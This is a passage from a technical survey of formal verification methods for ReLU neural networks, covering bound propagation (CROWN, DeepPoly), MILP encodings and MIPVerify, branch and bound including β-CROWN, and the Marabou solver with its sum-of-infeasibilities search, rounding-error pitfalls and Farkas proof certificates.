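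Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines and is as precise as DeepZ on fully connected ReLU networks. They measured the largest pixel change for which each method could prove that an image kept its label. On average, CROWN's was 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 units, and 26% larger on a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers. CROWN took roughly twice as long per image, about 4 seconds for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10 on one processor core.

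### Complete versions and successors

AI2, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN are incomplete because each analyses the input region only once. Singh and colleagues note that DeepPoly could become complete by repeatedly splitting the region, as ReluVal does.

RefineZono, from the same group, first analyses the network with zonotopes and, if the result is inconclusive, gives the bounds to a MILP solver, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. The MILP step makes it complete. On an MNIST network with 150 units, RefineZono was faster than the MILP verifier MIPVerify for changes of up to 0.03. After dividing the input region into 6,300 parts, it also verified a difficult ACAS Xu property more than four times as fast as Neurify, the successor that ReluVal's developers presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*.

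Other successors concentrated on speed. GPUPoly, the subject of *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, combines DeepPoly's back-substitution with interval analysis and runs on graphics processors.

The older methods remain in use. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) calls DeepPoly one of the most widely used verifiers based on abstract interpretation. When a task requires a very large number of queries, shapes simpler than DeepPoly's can be preferable. In a test with 750,000 queries on an MNIST network, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly about 8 times slower than DeepZ and 9.5 times slower than boxes, so the remaining experiments used only DeepZ and boxes. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's bounds and optimised slopes with branch and bound, has largely replaced the original tools for queries that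 need a definite answer.

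## Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

A single pass of bound propagation often returns "unknown". To get a definite answer, a verifier can instead encode the network exactly as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. A general solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX then does the case splitting.

### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

Let z be the input of an unstable ReLU, with z between l and u, and let y be its output. The MILP encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and requires

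y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d is 0, the first and third constraints make y equal to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If d is 1, the second and fourth make y equal to z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The remaining constraints in each case hold anyway because z lies between l and u. The encoding is therefore exact, and d records whether the unit is active, so a stable ReLU doesn't need it.

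A MILP solver starts by letting every d take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program with Planet's triangle around each ReLU. If this program has no solution, neither does the MILP. Otherwise, the solver picks a d with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another, and solves each subproblem the same way. This procedure is called *branch and bound*.

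The encoding stays exact if a large constant M replaces both −l and u, as in Reluplex's comparison with Gurobi. This saves the work of computing bounds but weakens the linear program. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the relaxed program lets f(x) − x reach M/2. With M = 1, the true bound, the solver could prove without branching that this difference never exceeds 1, but with M = 1,000 it has to branch even for this easy property. In a large network, a linear program this loose rules out very little until the solver has fixed most of the binary variables.

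A large M can also produce false counterexamples, because solvers accept binary variables that are slightly off 0 or 1. If a solver treats 0.00001 as 0 and M is 10,000, a supposedly inactive ReLU can output 0.1. Bunel and colleagues got invalid counterexamples from Gurobi on Ehlers's collision queries and attributed them to the large constants. The errors disappeared when they set Gurobi to minimise the network's output until it became negative, instead of accepting the first solution with a value of zero.

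### The first MILP verifiers

Two groups published MILP verifiers within a few months of Reluplex. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used interval arithmetic to choose a separate M for each ReLU. They also tried to tighten each M by solving a small MILP that covers only the unit and the layers just before it. In addition, they tried having the solver branch on the early layers first, since their states influence all later ones.

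They tested these ideas on single MNIST images with CPLEX, allowing an hour per query. Here δ limits the total change over all pixels, and a violation means that at least two other digits become as likely as the original one. The table gives some of their results, with times in seconds.

| Hidden units | δ | Verdict | M = 10,000 | M from interval arithmetic | Both further improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
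| 100 | 0.075 | robust | 478 | 187 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.025 | robust | 517 | 764 | 41 |
| 100 | 0.1 | robust | timeout | timeout | 2,016 |
| 100 | 0.075 | violated | 0.3 | 0.4 | 152 |
| 200 | 0.05 | robust | timeout | timeout | 66 |
| 200 | 0.05 | violated | timeout | 261 | 3,198 |

Interval arithmetic alone had mixed effects. The further improvements made hard proofs possible but slowed down every query that had a violation, probably because the solver could often find the violation without tight bounds.

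Cheng and colleagues also computed a robustness measure that covers every input the network assigns to a class with enough confidence, not just one image. Enough confidence means that the class's probability is at least α times that of any other class. The softmax layer computes these probabilities with exponentials, but the condition is equivalent to a linear one, that the class's score before softmax exceeds every other score by at least ln α. The hardest of these computations took about 37 minutes for a network with only 70 hidden units, even with heavy parallel processing.

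Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used one M for the whole network and solved the resulting program with Gurobi. Their main example was a controller with three layers of 16 ReLUs that balances a pole on a moving cart. They proved three properties about when the controller favors pushing right. Gurobi found a counterexample to a fourth, a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushed the wrong way. Each of these four queries took less than a second. The slowest of their control problems, with 232 hidden units, took 47 seconds.

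Lomuscio and Maganti concluded that Reluplex's designers had used linear programming much less efficiently than they had, because the Reluplex comparison stopped at 300 ReLUs and their own method handled more than 500. They based this on a text classifier with 512 ReLUs in a single layer. They fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and searched for an input that would produce an output they already knew was reachable. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, which makes good bounds much harder to obtain. Lomuscio and Maganti could not compare the methods directly because Katz and colleagues had not yet released their data.

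### Bound tightening in MIPVerify

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put most of their effort into computing the bounds before the search. Their tool, MIPVerify, keeps l and u separate, which makes a ReLU's triangle much smaller when one of them is close to 0. It also computes the bounds for the small region around the given image rather than for all possible images.

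Tight bounds take time to compute, so MIPVerify tightens them progressively. It first bounds a ReLU's input by interval arithmetic, and solves linear programs for better bounds only if the unit might still be unstable. In the first hidden layer it uses interval arithmetic alone, which is exact there because the pixels vary independently. It also bounds the output scores progressively, and drops any label whose highest possible score is below another label's lowest.

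Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each idea by removing it. They used an MNIST digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.1.

| Version of MIPVerify | Time for bounds (s) | Time for search (s) | Average number of subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
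| Bounds for all possible images | 1.49, after an initial 3,593 | 56.47 | 650 | 0.47% |
| One M per ReLU in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3% |

Replacing the separate bounds l and u with a single bound M made the verifier about 1,300 times slower. Most of the extra time went into computing bounds, presumably because the linear programs that compute them use the same relaxation, and loose bounds in one layer loosen the bounds in the next. The full version settled more than 95% of the images without branching.

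While a MILP solver searches for a maximum, it keeps a proven upper bound on the answer, so a verifier can stop the solver at any time and use that bound. Tjeng and colleagues therefore disagree with Cheng and colleagues, who had warned that small MILPs give correct bounds only if the solver runs to the end.

### Exact error rates for image networks

This efficiency let Tjeng and colleagues check all 10,000 MNIST test images and compute a network's *adversarial error*, the share of images that it misclassifies or could misclassify after an allowed change. The table compares their results with PGD, a strong gradient-based attack, and with the best earlier guarantee. It gives a range where some images reached the 20-minute limit.

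| Network | ReLUs (average unstable) | Change per pixel | Error found by PGD | Error according to MIPVerify | Earlier upper limit | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter's training | 4,804 (121) | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, trained on PGD's examples | 4,804 (546) | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | – | 136 |
| MNIST, larger version of the first | 48,064 (312) | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% | 46 |
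| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 (298) | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% | 312 |
| MNIST, Wong and Kolter's training | 4,804 (173) | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 107,496 (1,906) | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% | 15 |

The first row is for the network that Wong and Kolter guaranteed to have an error of at most 5.8%. Its exact error is 4.38%, so their guarantee and the PGD attack were both fairly close. At a change of 0.4, PGD missed far more, about a fifth of the vulnerable images. It was most likely to fail when an image's nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the allowed region.

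The number of unstable ReLUs predicts running time much better than the network's size does. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second has over four times as many unstable units and took nearly 40 times as long. The network with only 500 ReLUs was the slowest, because more than half of them were unstable and MIPVerify couldn't rule out any labels in advance. Setting 80% of that network's first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero reduced the average time from 312 to 70 seconds and barely changed its accuracy.

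The result for more than 100,000 ReLUs is less impressive than it sounds, because training had made nearly all of those units stable and the network misclassifies 73% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images.

The choice of solver also affects running time. On the first network in the table, the free solver GLPK took ten times as long as Gurobi and timed out on almost 4% of the images. Reluplex and Planet both use GLPK, so comparing them with Gurobi-based tools partly measures the difference between the solvers.

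### Reluplex's comparison with Gurobi

Tjeng and colleagues found MIPVerify to be 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example to an MNIST image. The test networks had only 40 and 60 hidden ReLUs, and the times for Reluplex came from an earlier paper, so the hardware may have differed. The task also suits a MILP solver, which can minimise a distance directly. Reluplex returns only yes or no, so it needs repeated queries to narrow the distance down.

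Even so, this work suggests that having to use a single very large M put Gurobi at a severe disadvantage in Reluplex's own tests. MIPVerify became about 1,300 times slower with a much milder version of this problem.

A better encoding does not necessarily reverse the ranking on ACAS Xu, though. Bunel and colleagues gave Gurobi separate bounds computed with Planet's linear programs and ran it on 188 ACAS Xu queries for up to two hours each. Reluplex solved 149, the most of any existing method they tested. Many ACAS Xu properties cover a large part of the input space, so even carefully computed bounds leave many units unstable. MIPVerify's advantage comes from tests on small regions around single images, where most units are stable. Neither set of tests shows that one approach is better in general.

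### One description for all complete methods

In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel and colleagues argued that Reluplex, Planet and MILP solvers all carry out the same algorithm. Their formulation expresses the property as a single number that is negative exactly when the property fails. If the property is that the output c·v is at least b, the number is c·v − b. Properties that combine conditions with "and" or "or" need extra max-pooling layers. The verifier then must decide whether the number's smallest possible value is negative.

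Branch and bound keeps a list of subproblems and repeats three steps.

1. It picks a subproblem and splits it.
2. It computes a lower bound on the value in each part, usually from a relaxation. If the bound is positive, that part contains no violation, and the algorithm discards it.
3. It looks for an actual input with a negative value. If it finds one, it stops and returns the counterexample.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds. The methods differ in how they split, bound and look for counterexamples. The last three rows of the table are Bunel and colleagues' own methods.

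| Method | Splits on | Relaxation used for bounds | Search for counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | a ReLU that it has repaired too often | y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u | repairs to ReLU pairs |
| Planet | any undecided ReLU | triangles from before the search | only when every ReLU has a state |
| MILP solver | a binary variable | binary variables between 0 and 1 | the solver's general heuristics |
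| reluBaB | a ReLU | triangles recalculated for each subproblem | random inputs |
| BaB | the input with the widest range | same as reluBaB | random inputs |
| BaBSB | the input that most improves a quick bound | same as reluBaB | random inputs |

The Reluplex paper presents the algorithm's repairs as an extension of simplex. These repairs search for a counterexample. Finding one ends the query, but a proof that none exists can come only from the relaxation and the splits.

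BaBSB solved 185 of the 188 ACAS Xu queries within an hour and matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. It took 1.81 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.017 for the MILP solver, but needed far fewer subproblems. Its rule for choosing which input to split accounts for much of the gain. BaBSB computes a quick bound for every possible split with Wong and Kolter's backward pass, then makes the split with the best result. This cut the number of subproblems to about a tenth of BaB's. Splitting on inputs made little difference by itself, as BaB did only slightly better than reluBaB. The rest of the improvement came from recalculating the bounds, which matters more in deeper networks.

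ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so we can infer little from these results about image networks, which have too many inputs for input splitting to work. Most methods solved all of Ehlers's collision queries in about 10 seconds, but reluBaB was much slower. Bunel and colleagues also built 27 queries about MNIST networks of varying size, and no method solved more than half of them. More inputs, wider layers and a smaller margin made these queries harder for all the methods, so the difficulty seems to come from the problems themselves.

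### Multipliers in place of linear programs

Recalculating the bounds of 300 ReLUs can take up to 600 linear programs per subproblem, one for each upper and lower bound. LP solvers usually run on CPUs, whereas bound propagation consists of matrix multiplications, which GPUs can perform for thousands of subproblems at once. Li, Song and Li (2026) explain in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that adding exact LP solving to a GPU-based verifier would leave the GPU idle until the LP solver finished.

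Plain bound propagation can't make full use of a split. A split adds a constraint such as z ≥ 0 on a hidden unit. The constraint fixes the slope of that unit's ReLU, but the final bound still covers every input in the original box, including those for which z is negative. The verifier β-CROWN, introduced in 2021, solves this with a multiplier β for each split.

The running example shows how the multiplier works. Suppose the first ReLU is active, so x ≥ 0. Its output equals x, and the difference f(x) − x becomes −b, where b is the second ReLU's output. The triangle gives b ≤ (1 − x)/2, so

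f(x) − x ≥ −(1 − x)/2.

Over the original range [−1, 1], the right side can be as low as −1. The lowest point is at x = −1, which the split has already excluded. For any β ≥ 0, the quantity βx cannot be negative when x ≥ 0, so subtracting it leaves a valid bound:

f(x) − x ≥ −(1 − x)/2 − βx = −1/2 + (1/2 − β)x.

Over [−1, 1], the right side is at least −1/2 − |1/2 − β|. Raising β from 0 to 1/2 improves this bound from −1 to −1/2, the value a linear program with the constraint x ≥ 0 would give.

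This still doesn't prove that the difference stays above −1/4, but the verifier can also use a multiplier for the hidden units' bounds. The box alone limits the second ReLU's input, −x, to at most 1. When x ≥ 0, the input is also at most −x + βx, which is 0 everywhere when β = 1. The second ReLU is therefore inactive, so b is 0 and the proof is complete. Planet got the same result by passing bounds through the network after each choice.

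When a split makes a ReLU inactive, the constraint is z ≤ 0 and the signs reverse. Like the slopes, the multipliers β are variables of the dual linear program. The verifier improves both by gradient steps, and every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, no relaxation remains, and the best multipliers give the exact answer.

α,β-CROWN combines optimised slopes (the α) and multipliers (the β) with branch and bound on ReLU states, which makes it a complete verifier. β-CROWN's developers reported that their method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with an LP solver. This is the largest gain they saw, not an average, and it combines a change of algorithm with a change of hardware.

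### Choosing which ReLU to split

Bounds that are faster to compute let a verifier examine many more subproblems, but poorly chosen splits can still waste that work. BaBSR, a common rule for choosing splits, uses the dual calculation, in which the bound is a sum with a term for each ReLU. These terms give a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the bound. The estimate describes the whole region, but a proof may be failing because of one small part of it.

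Li and colleagues therefore look at the point where the proof fails. Bound propagation gives a lower bound on the safety margin that is linear in the inputs. Over a box, this bound is smallest at a corner, which the verifier finds by setting each input to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. If the real network violates the property at that corner, the verifier has found a real counterexample and stops. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier measures how far each relaxed ReLU is from the true one at that corner.

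In their example, two ReLUs have equal influence on the output. The first has an input between −2 and 18, and the second between −4 and 4. A rule based on width would split the first. But if the spurious counterexample gives them inputs of 8 and 0, the upper side of the triangle is 1 above the true output for the first and 2 above it for the second, so splitting the second removes the larger error.

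NeVer lacked this guided refinement. Li and colleagues built their rule into α,β-CROWN. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, they report smaller searches and shorter running times than with established rules.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of split to check that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs, a property that Katz and colleagues could prove only for small networks. The verifier compares two copies of the network and splits on whether a unit's input is larger in the first copy or the second. If the input is larger by Δ in the first copy, the ReLU's output there is larger by between 0 and Δ. This method solved more of the 817 problems tested than splitting individual ReLUs did. It is still incomplete, because even after a split the difference between the two ReLU outputs is not fixed exactly.

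### Cutting planes

A verifier can also reduce branching by adding constraints to the relaxation. The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU when it is treated as a function of a single number. But that number is a weighted sum of other values, and Tjeng and colleagues note that bounds on those values can provide further constraints.

In the earlier example, s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The triangles allow s to reach 3, but its true maximum is 2. Since x₁ is at most 1, the first ReLU's output is at most 1 + x₂. This holds when the unit is active, because x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 + x₂, and when it is inactive, because 1 + x₂ is never negative. Similarly, the second ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂. Adding these limits gives s ≤ 2, which is exact, so no split is needed.

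*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2019) gives a complete set of such constraints for a single ReLU. They make the relaxation as tight as any linear description of that ReLU and its inputs can be, and the encoding still needs only one binary variable. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a solver can avoid listing them all by adding a constraint, called a *cutting plane*, only when the current solution violates it. The constraints are tight for one ReLU at a time, so a network with several layers generally still needs some branching.

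### Fewer binary variables

All the encodings above use one binary variable for each unstable ReLU. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that the last hidden layer needs fewer. In the running example, let a and b be the outputs of the two ReLUs, and suppose the solver minimises a − b − x. Minimising pushes a down to the larger of its lower limits, 0 and x, which is exactly ReLU(x), so the first ReLU needs no binary variable. But minimising pushes b up, so the second ReLU still needs one to keep b from rising above its true value.

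In general, when a verifier minimises an output, the ReLUs in the last hidden layer with positive weights need no binary variables, and when it maximises the output, those with negative weights need none. On average, this halves the number of binary variables for that layer. Xu and colleagues prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP. They also find that the worst-case number of combinations is lowest when positive and negative weights are equally common. With ten unstable ReLUs divided equally, finding both the minimum and the maximum involves at most 2⁵ + 2⁵ = 64 combinations. If nine of the weights have the same sign, the limit is 2⁹ + 2¹ = 514.

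To extend the benefit to the whole network, their verifier LayerABS treats each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last. It uses the smaller encoding to compute tight bounds for the next layer's inputs, and these bounds make some later ReLUs stable. Xu and colleagues report that, in the best cases among their benchmarks, LayerABS reduced running times by 58.3% compared with MIPVerify and 66.7% compared with β-CROWN.

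The encoding alone, without the layer-by-layer bounds, saved up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP. That comparison may be too favourable. Xu and colleagues attribute the standard encoding to Tjeng and colleagues, but the version they print uses a single M equal to the larger of −l and u. Tjeng and colleagues kept the two bounds separate, which mattered more than anything else they tested. If the baseline used the printed version, the saving might be smaller against an encoding with separate bounds.

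## Marabou: the simplex line after Reluplex, rounding errors and checkable proofs

Reluplex was a prototype built around the GLPK library. In 2019, its designers and several colleagues released Marabou, a solver written from scratch that has since replaced most of Reluplex's parts, including the repairs that were its original contribution. A rounding error or a bug can make nearly any fast verifier report a proof where none exists, and the same group has also worked on this problem.

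### What Marabou kept and changed

The first version of Marabou kept Reluplex's main loop of simplex steps, repairs and delayed splits. Its developers wrote their own simplex engine because translating queries into GLPK and reading back the results had slowed Reluplex down.

Marabou also lets developers add any piecewise linear activation function by supplying routines that check whether the current values satisfy the function, propose repairs, list its linear cases and derive new bounds. For y = max(x₁, x₂), for example, the cases are "y = x₁ and x₁ ≥ x₂" and "y = x₂ and x₂ ≥ x₁".

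The first version of Marabou borrowed ReluVal's symbolic intervals, which use the structure of the whole network, whereas Reluplex had derived bounds from one equation at a time. It could also divide the input region among several processors. If Marabou did not finish a part within a time limit, it split that part into smaller ones and allowed more time for each. With four cores, it was generally faster than Planet on the ACAS Xu queries but slower than ReluVal. With 64 cores, it was faster than ReluVal on average.

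Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe a much more thorough revision.

| | Reluplex (2017) | Marabou (2019) | Marabou 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP engine | modified GLPK | its own | its own, or Gurobi |
| Nonlinear functions | ReLU | ReLU, max | more than ten, including sigmoid |
| Bounds from the whole network | none | symbolic intervals | DeepPoly/CROWN by default, six other methods |
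| Search between splits | repairs | repairs | sum of infeasibilities |
| Parallel search | none | by input region | by input region or activation state, or with different random seeds |
| Proofs of UNSAT | none | none | optional |

Marabou 2.0 makes case splits take much less computation by adding a variable a = f − b, which is never negative, for each ReLU with input b and output f. To make the ReLU active, it sets the upper bound of a to 0, and to make it inactive, it sets the upper bounds of b and f to 0. A split therefore changes only bounds and adds no equations, as in Dutertre and de Moura's solver. The change cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

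Wu and colleagues compared the new version of Marabou with an early one on 745 queries from four applications, using one core and no external solver. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou came second overall and first among CPU-based tools.

Because users can add their own constraints, Marabou can also check properties that span several steps of a system's behaviour. To look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation, researchers encoded k copies of its controller, linked each copy's action to the next copy's input, and required the final state to equal the first. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and the researchers observed some of these loops on the real robot.

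### Minimising the total violation

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time, and each repair can undo an earlier one. Simplex has the same problem with bounds. One remedy is to minimise the *sum of infeasibilities*, the total amount by which the variables violate their bounds. King, Barrett and Dutertre brought this method to SMT solvers in 2013. In Albarghouthi's example, which compares simplex to a game of Whac-A-Mole, the first repair breaks a new constraint but still lowers the total from 2 to 1, and the second lowers it to 0. If the smallest possible total is above 0, the constraints have no solution.

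Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, apply this idea to ReLUs. They start from Planet's linear program, with a triangle around each unstable ReLU, and define the error of a ReLU as

min(f − b, f).

The first term is 0 if the ReLU behaves as active, and the second is 0 if it behaves as inactive. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle, so the errors of all the ReLUs add up to 0 only at an actual input of the network and its corresponding output.

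An LP solver can't minimise this sum directly, because each error is the smaller of two expressions. It can if a *pattern* fixes which expression to use for each ReLU. With n ReLUs there are 2^n patterns, and the method, called DeepSoI, searches them at random. It picks a ReLU, switches its expression and solves the new linear program. It keeps the change if the total falls, and sometimes keeps it even if the total rises, which helps it escape local minima. With the published settings, it accepts an increase of 0.1 with a probability of about 37%.

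Suppose the query in the running example asks for an x in [−1, 1] with f(x) ≥ 1/2. The linear program might first return x = 0, f₁ = 1/2 and f₂ = 0, which violates the first ReLU. If the pattern sets both ReLUs to inactive, the total is f₁ + f₂, which cannot fall below 1/2. Switching the first ReLU to active changes the total to (f₁ − x) + f₂. The LP solver can reduce this to 0 by moving x to 1/2, and the result is a real solution.

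If the query instead asks for f(x) − x ≥ 1/4, the smallest total is 1/4 for each of the four patterns, so no solution exists. Checking every pattern is impractical for a larger network, so DeepSoI stops after two rejected changes. The solver then splits on the ReLU whose switches have recently changed the total most.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 990 robustness queries about 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Each run used one processor core and had a one-hour time limit.

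| Method | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| Linear programs and splitting | 463 |
| The same, with the sum of infeasibilities | 711 |
| The same, with the new rule for splitting | 730 |
| Gurobi, with a MILP encoding | 673 |
| ERAN, which combines DeepPoly with Gurobi | 663 |

The first two rows use the same initial bounds and the same splitting rule, so the extra 248 queries are mainly due to the new objective. The version in the first row makes no repairs, so it is not a test of Reluplex. Most of the gain over ERAN came from queries that have a counterexample, which the method looks for. ERAN solved more queries when the time limit was under 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues left out verifiers that run on graphics processors, such as α,β-CROWN, so the results don't show how the method compares with the fastest tools.

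DeepSoI is now Marabou's default. According to Wu and colleagues (2024), it consistently outperforms the Reluplex procedure and would eventually find a solution, if one exists, even without splitting. Reluplex, by contrast, can cycle between repairs until a split ends the cycle.

### Conv-Reluplex

*Conv-Reluplex* keeps the original solver, which is restricted to fully connected layers. It first runs an image through the network's convolutional and pooling layers, then gives Reluplex only the fully connected layers that follow. Reluplex checks whether changing each of the values entering those layers (the features) by up to δ can change the label. For one handwritten 6, it found no wrong label at δ = 0.2, but at δ = 0.3 the network could classify the digit as a 5.

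The framework works backwards to turn such a counterexample into an image. At a convolutional layer with ReLUs, it uses a linear program to find inputs that give the required outputs. A positive output fixes the weighted sum, while an output of 0 only requires the sum to be at most 0. If the linear program has no solution, the framework discards the counterexample as spurious.

A proof from this framework covers a region of features rather than images. A small change to the pixels might move a feature by more than δ, so the proof doesn't establish robustness in the usual sense. The backward step may also produce an image without the features that Reluplex found. For max-pooling, it lowers any value that exceeds the required maximum but never raises one. If the largest of four values is 6 and the counterexample needs 7, the reconstruction still gives 6.

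Retraining on the generated images raised the network's accuracy on other images of this kind from 0% to 99.65%, with almost no loss on ordinary digits. The same method produced both the training and the test images, so this result is circular in the way Bastani and colleagues criticised. Marabou has accepted convolutional layers directly since 2019.

### How rounding can make a verdict wrong

Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because a large network can require millions of pivots, during which exact fractions may grow very long. To keep rounding errors small, Katz and colleagues made the solver avoid, where possible, pivots that divide by extremely small numbers. Every 5,000 pivots, it also recalculates the basic variables from the original equations, using the current values of the nonbasic ones, and adds up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds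 the tableau from the original equations, which takes far fewer pivots than the search has made and so accumulates less error. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds.

Katz and colleagues state that restoring the tableau increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee soundness. The test compares variable values, whereas an UNSAT verdict depends on bounds. A bound derived from a slightly inaccurate row could exclude a real violation.

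False counterexamples, such as those Bunel and colleagues got from Gurobi, are easier to detect than false UNSAT results, because running the network on the reported input exposes them. A false UNSAT result comes with no input to test. Another solver may contradict it, but only if that solver finishes the query.

Attackers can also exploit rounding errors. In 2021, Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for images that a complete verifier had verified as robust, and Zombori and colleagues built networks that made a complete verifier return a wrong result.

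This can happen in a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the unit computes h = ReLU(x + 10¹⁶), the output is h − 10¹⁶, and the input x lies in [0, 1]. In exact arithmetic, the output is x. A double-precision number holds only about 16 significant digits, so adding x to 10¹⁶ leaves it unchanged and the output is 0. A verifier that uses double precision without allowing for rounding would report that the output never exceeds 0.5, but on a system with higher precision, an input of 0.9 gives an output of 0.9.

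Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not remove the mismatch. An exact verifier would return x = 0.9 as a counterexample, but a network running in double precision would output 0 for that input. A verdict about the deployed network has to account for the number format and order of operations its software uses.

### Farkas certificates

To catch these errors, a verifier can produce a proof with each UNSAT verdict, which a much simpler program can then check. SAT and SMT solvers have long worked this way. The alternative is to prove that the verifier itself is correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, consider this close to infeasible because a mature verifier is a large and complex program.

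For linear constraints, the proof can be a short list of numbers. Take the two inequalities

2x − 2y ≥ 3

3y − 3x ≥ −4.

Multiplying 2x − 2y ≥ 3 by 3 and 3y − 3x ≥ −4 by 2 gives 6x − 6y ≥ 9 and 6y − 6x ≥ −8. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 1, so no x and y satisfy both inequalities. The multipliers 3 and 2 are a *certificate* of this. Finding them may take some work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Farkas' lemma*, a classical theorem, states that every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has such a certificate.

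In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) adapted the lemma to the equations and bounds that simplex uses. The certificate has one multiplier for each equation. Adding the multiplied equations gives an expression that must equal 0. If the bounds on the variables force this expression to be negative, the constraints have no solution.

Simplex produces these multipliers as it runs, since every row of its tableau is a combination of the original equations. Bound tightening makes them harder to obtain because a run can derive thousands of bounds, each depending on earlier ones. Isac and colleagues have the solver keep only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a bound improves, the solver updates that bound's list so that the new bound follows directly from the original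 bounds and those added by splits.

### A proof for the running example

A network also needs case splits, so its proof is a tree. Each branching point splits on a ReLU, and each end point, or leaf, has its own certificate. For the running example, let f₁ and f₂ be the outputs of the two ReLUs and d the difference f(x) − x. The query asks whether d can be at least 1/4. Using the extra variables from Marabou 2.0, the equations are

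f₁ − f₂ − x − d = 0

f₁ − x − a₁ = 0

f₂ + x − a₂ = 0,

where f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂ are at least 0.

The proof splits on the first ReLU. If it is active, a₁ is at most 0. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

−f₂ − d + a₁ = 0.

But the left side is at most −1/4, because f₂ is at least 0, d is at least 1/4 and a₁ is at most 0. The certificate for this leaf is therefore (1, −1, 0). If the ReLU is inactive, f₁ is at most 0. Adding the third equation to the first gives f₁ − d − a₂ = 0, and the left side is again at most −1/4. The second certificate is (1, 0, 1).

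A checker accepts the proof if the equations match the query, the two leaves cover both states of the ReLU, and each certificate leads to a contradiction. These checks don't depend on how the solver selected its pivots or splits.

A certificate can also survive small rounding errors. Suppose the solver returns (1, −0.999, 0) for the first leaf. The combination is then

0.001f₁ − f₂ − 0.001x − d + 0.999a₁ = 0.

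With f₁ at most 1 and x at least 0, the left side is at most −0.249, so the certificate is still valid. A solver can therefore search in floating-point arithmetic and leave the exact calculation to the checker. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for an exact check grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a solver-independent format for such certificates.

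Some deductions are not linear and need a separate rule. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 0, its output is 0. The proof records each such step as a *lemma*, with the multipliers that prove the input bound and the name of the rule that gives the output bound.

### Proofs for ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and ran it on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which 113 were UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of them. For 97 of the 113 queries, it accepted every leaf. Most of the other 16 had very few rejected leaves, but one had many, probably because of a numerical problem in the query.

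A verdict can be correct even if its certificate is rejected. The exact-arithmetic solver cvc5 confirmed that all 77 leaves were unsatisfiable, taking less than 20 seconds per query. General SMT solvers had failed on whole ACAS Xu networks, but splitting had already made these leaves much easier. A fast verifier can do most of the search and leave the numerically difficult parts to an exact solver.

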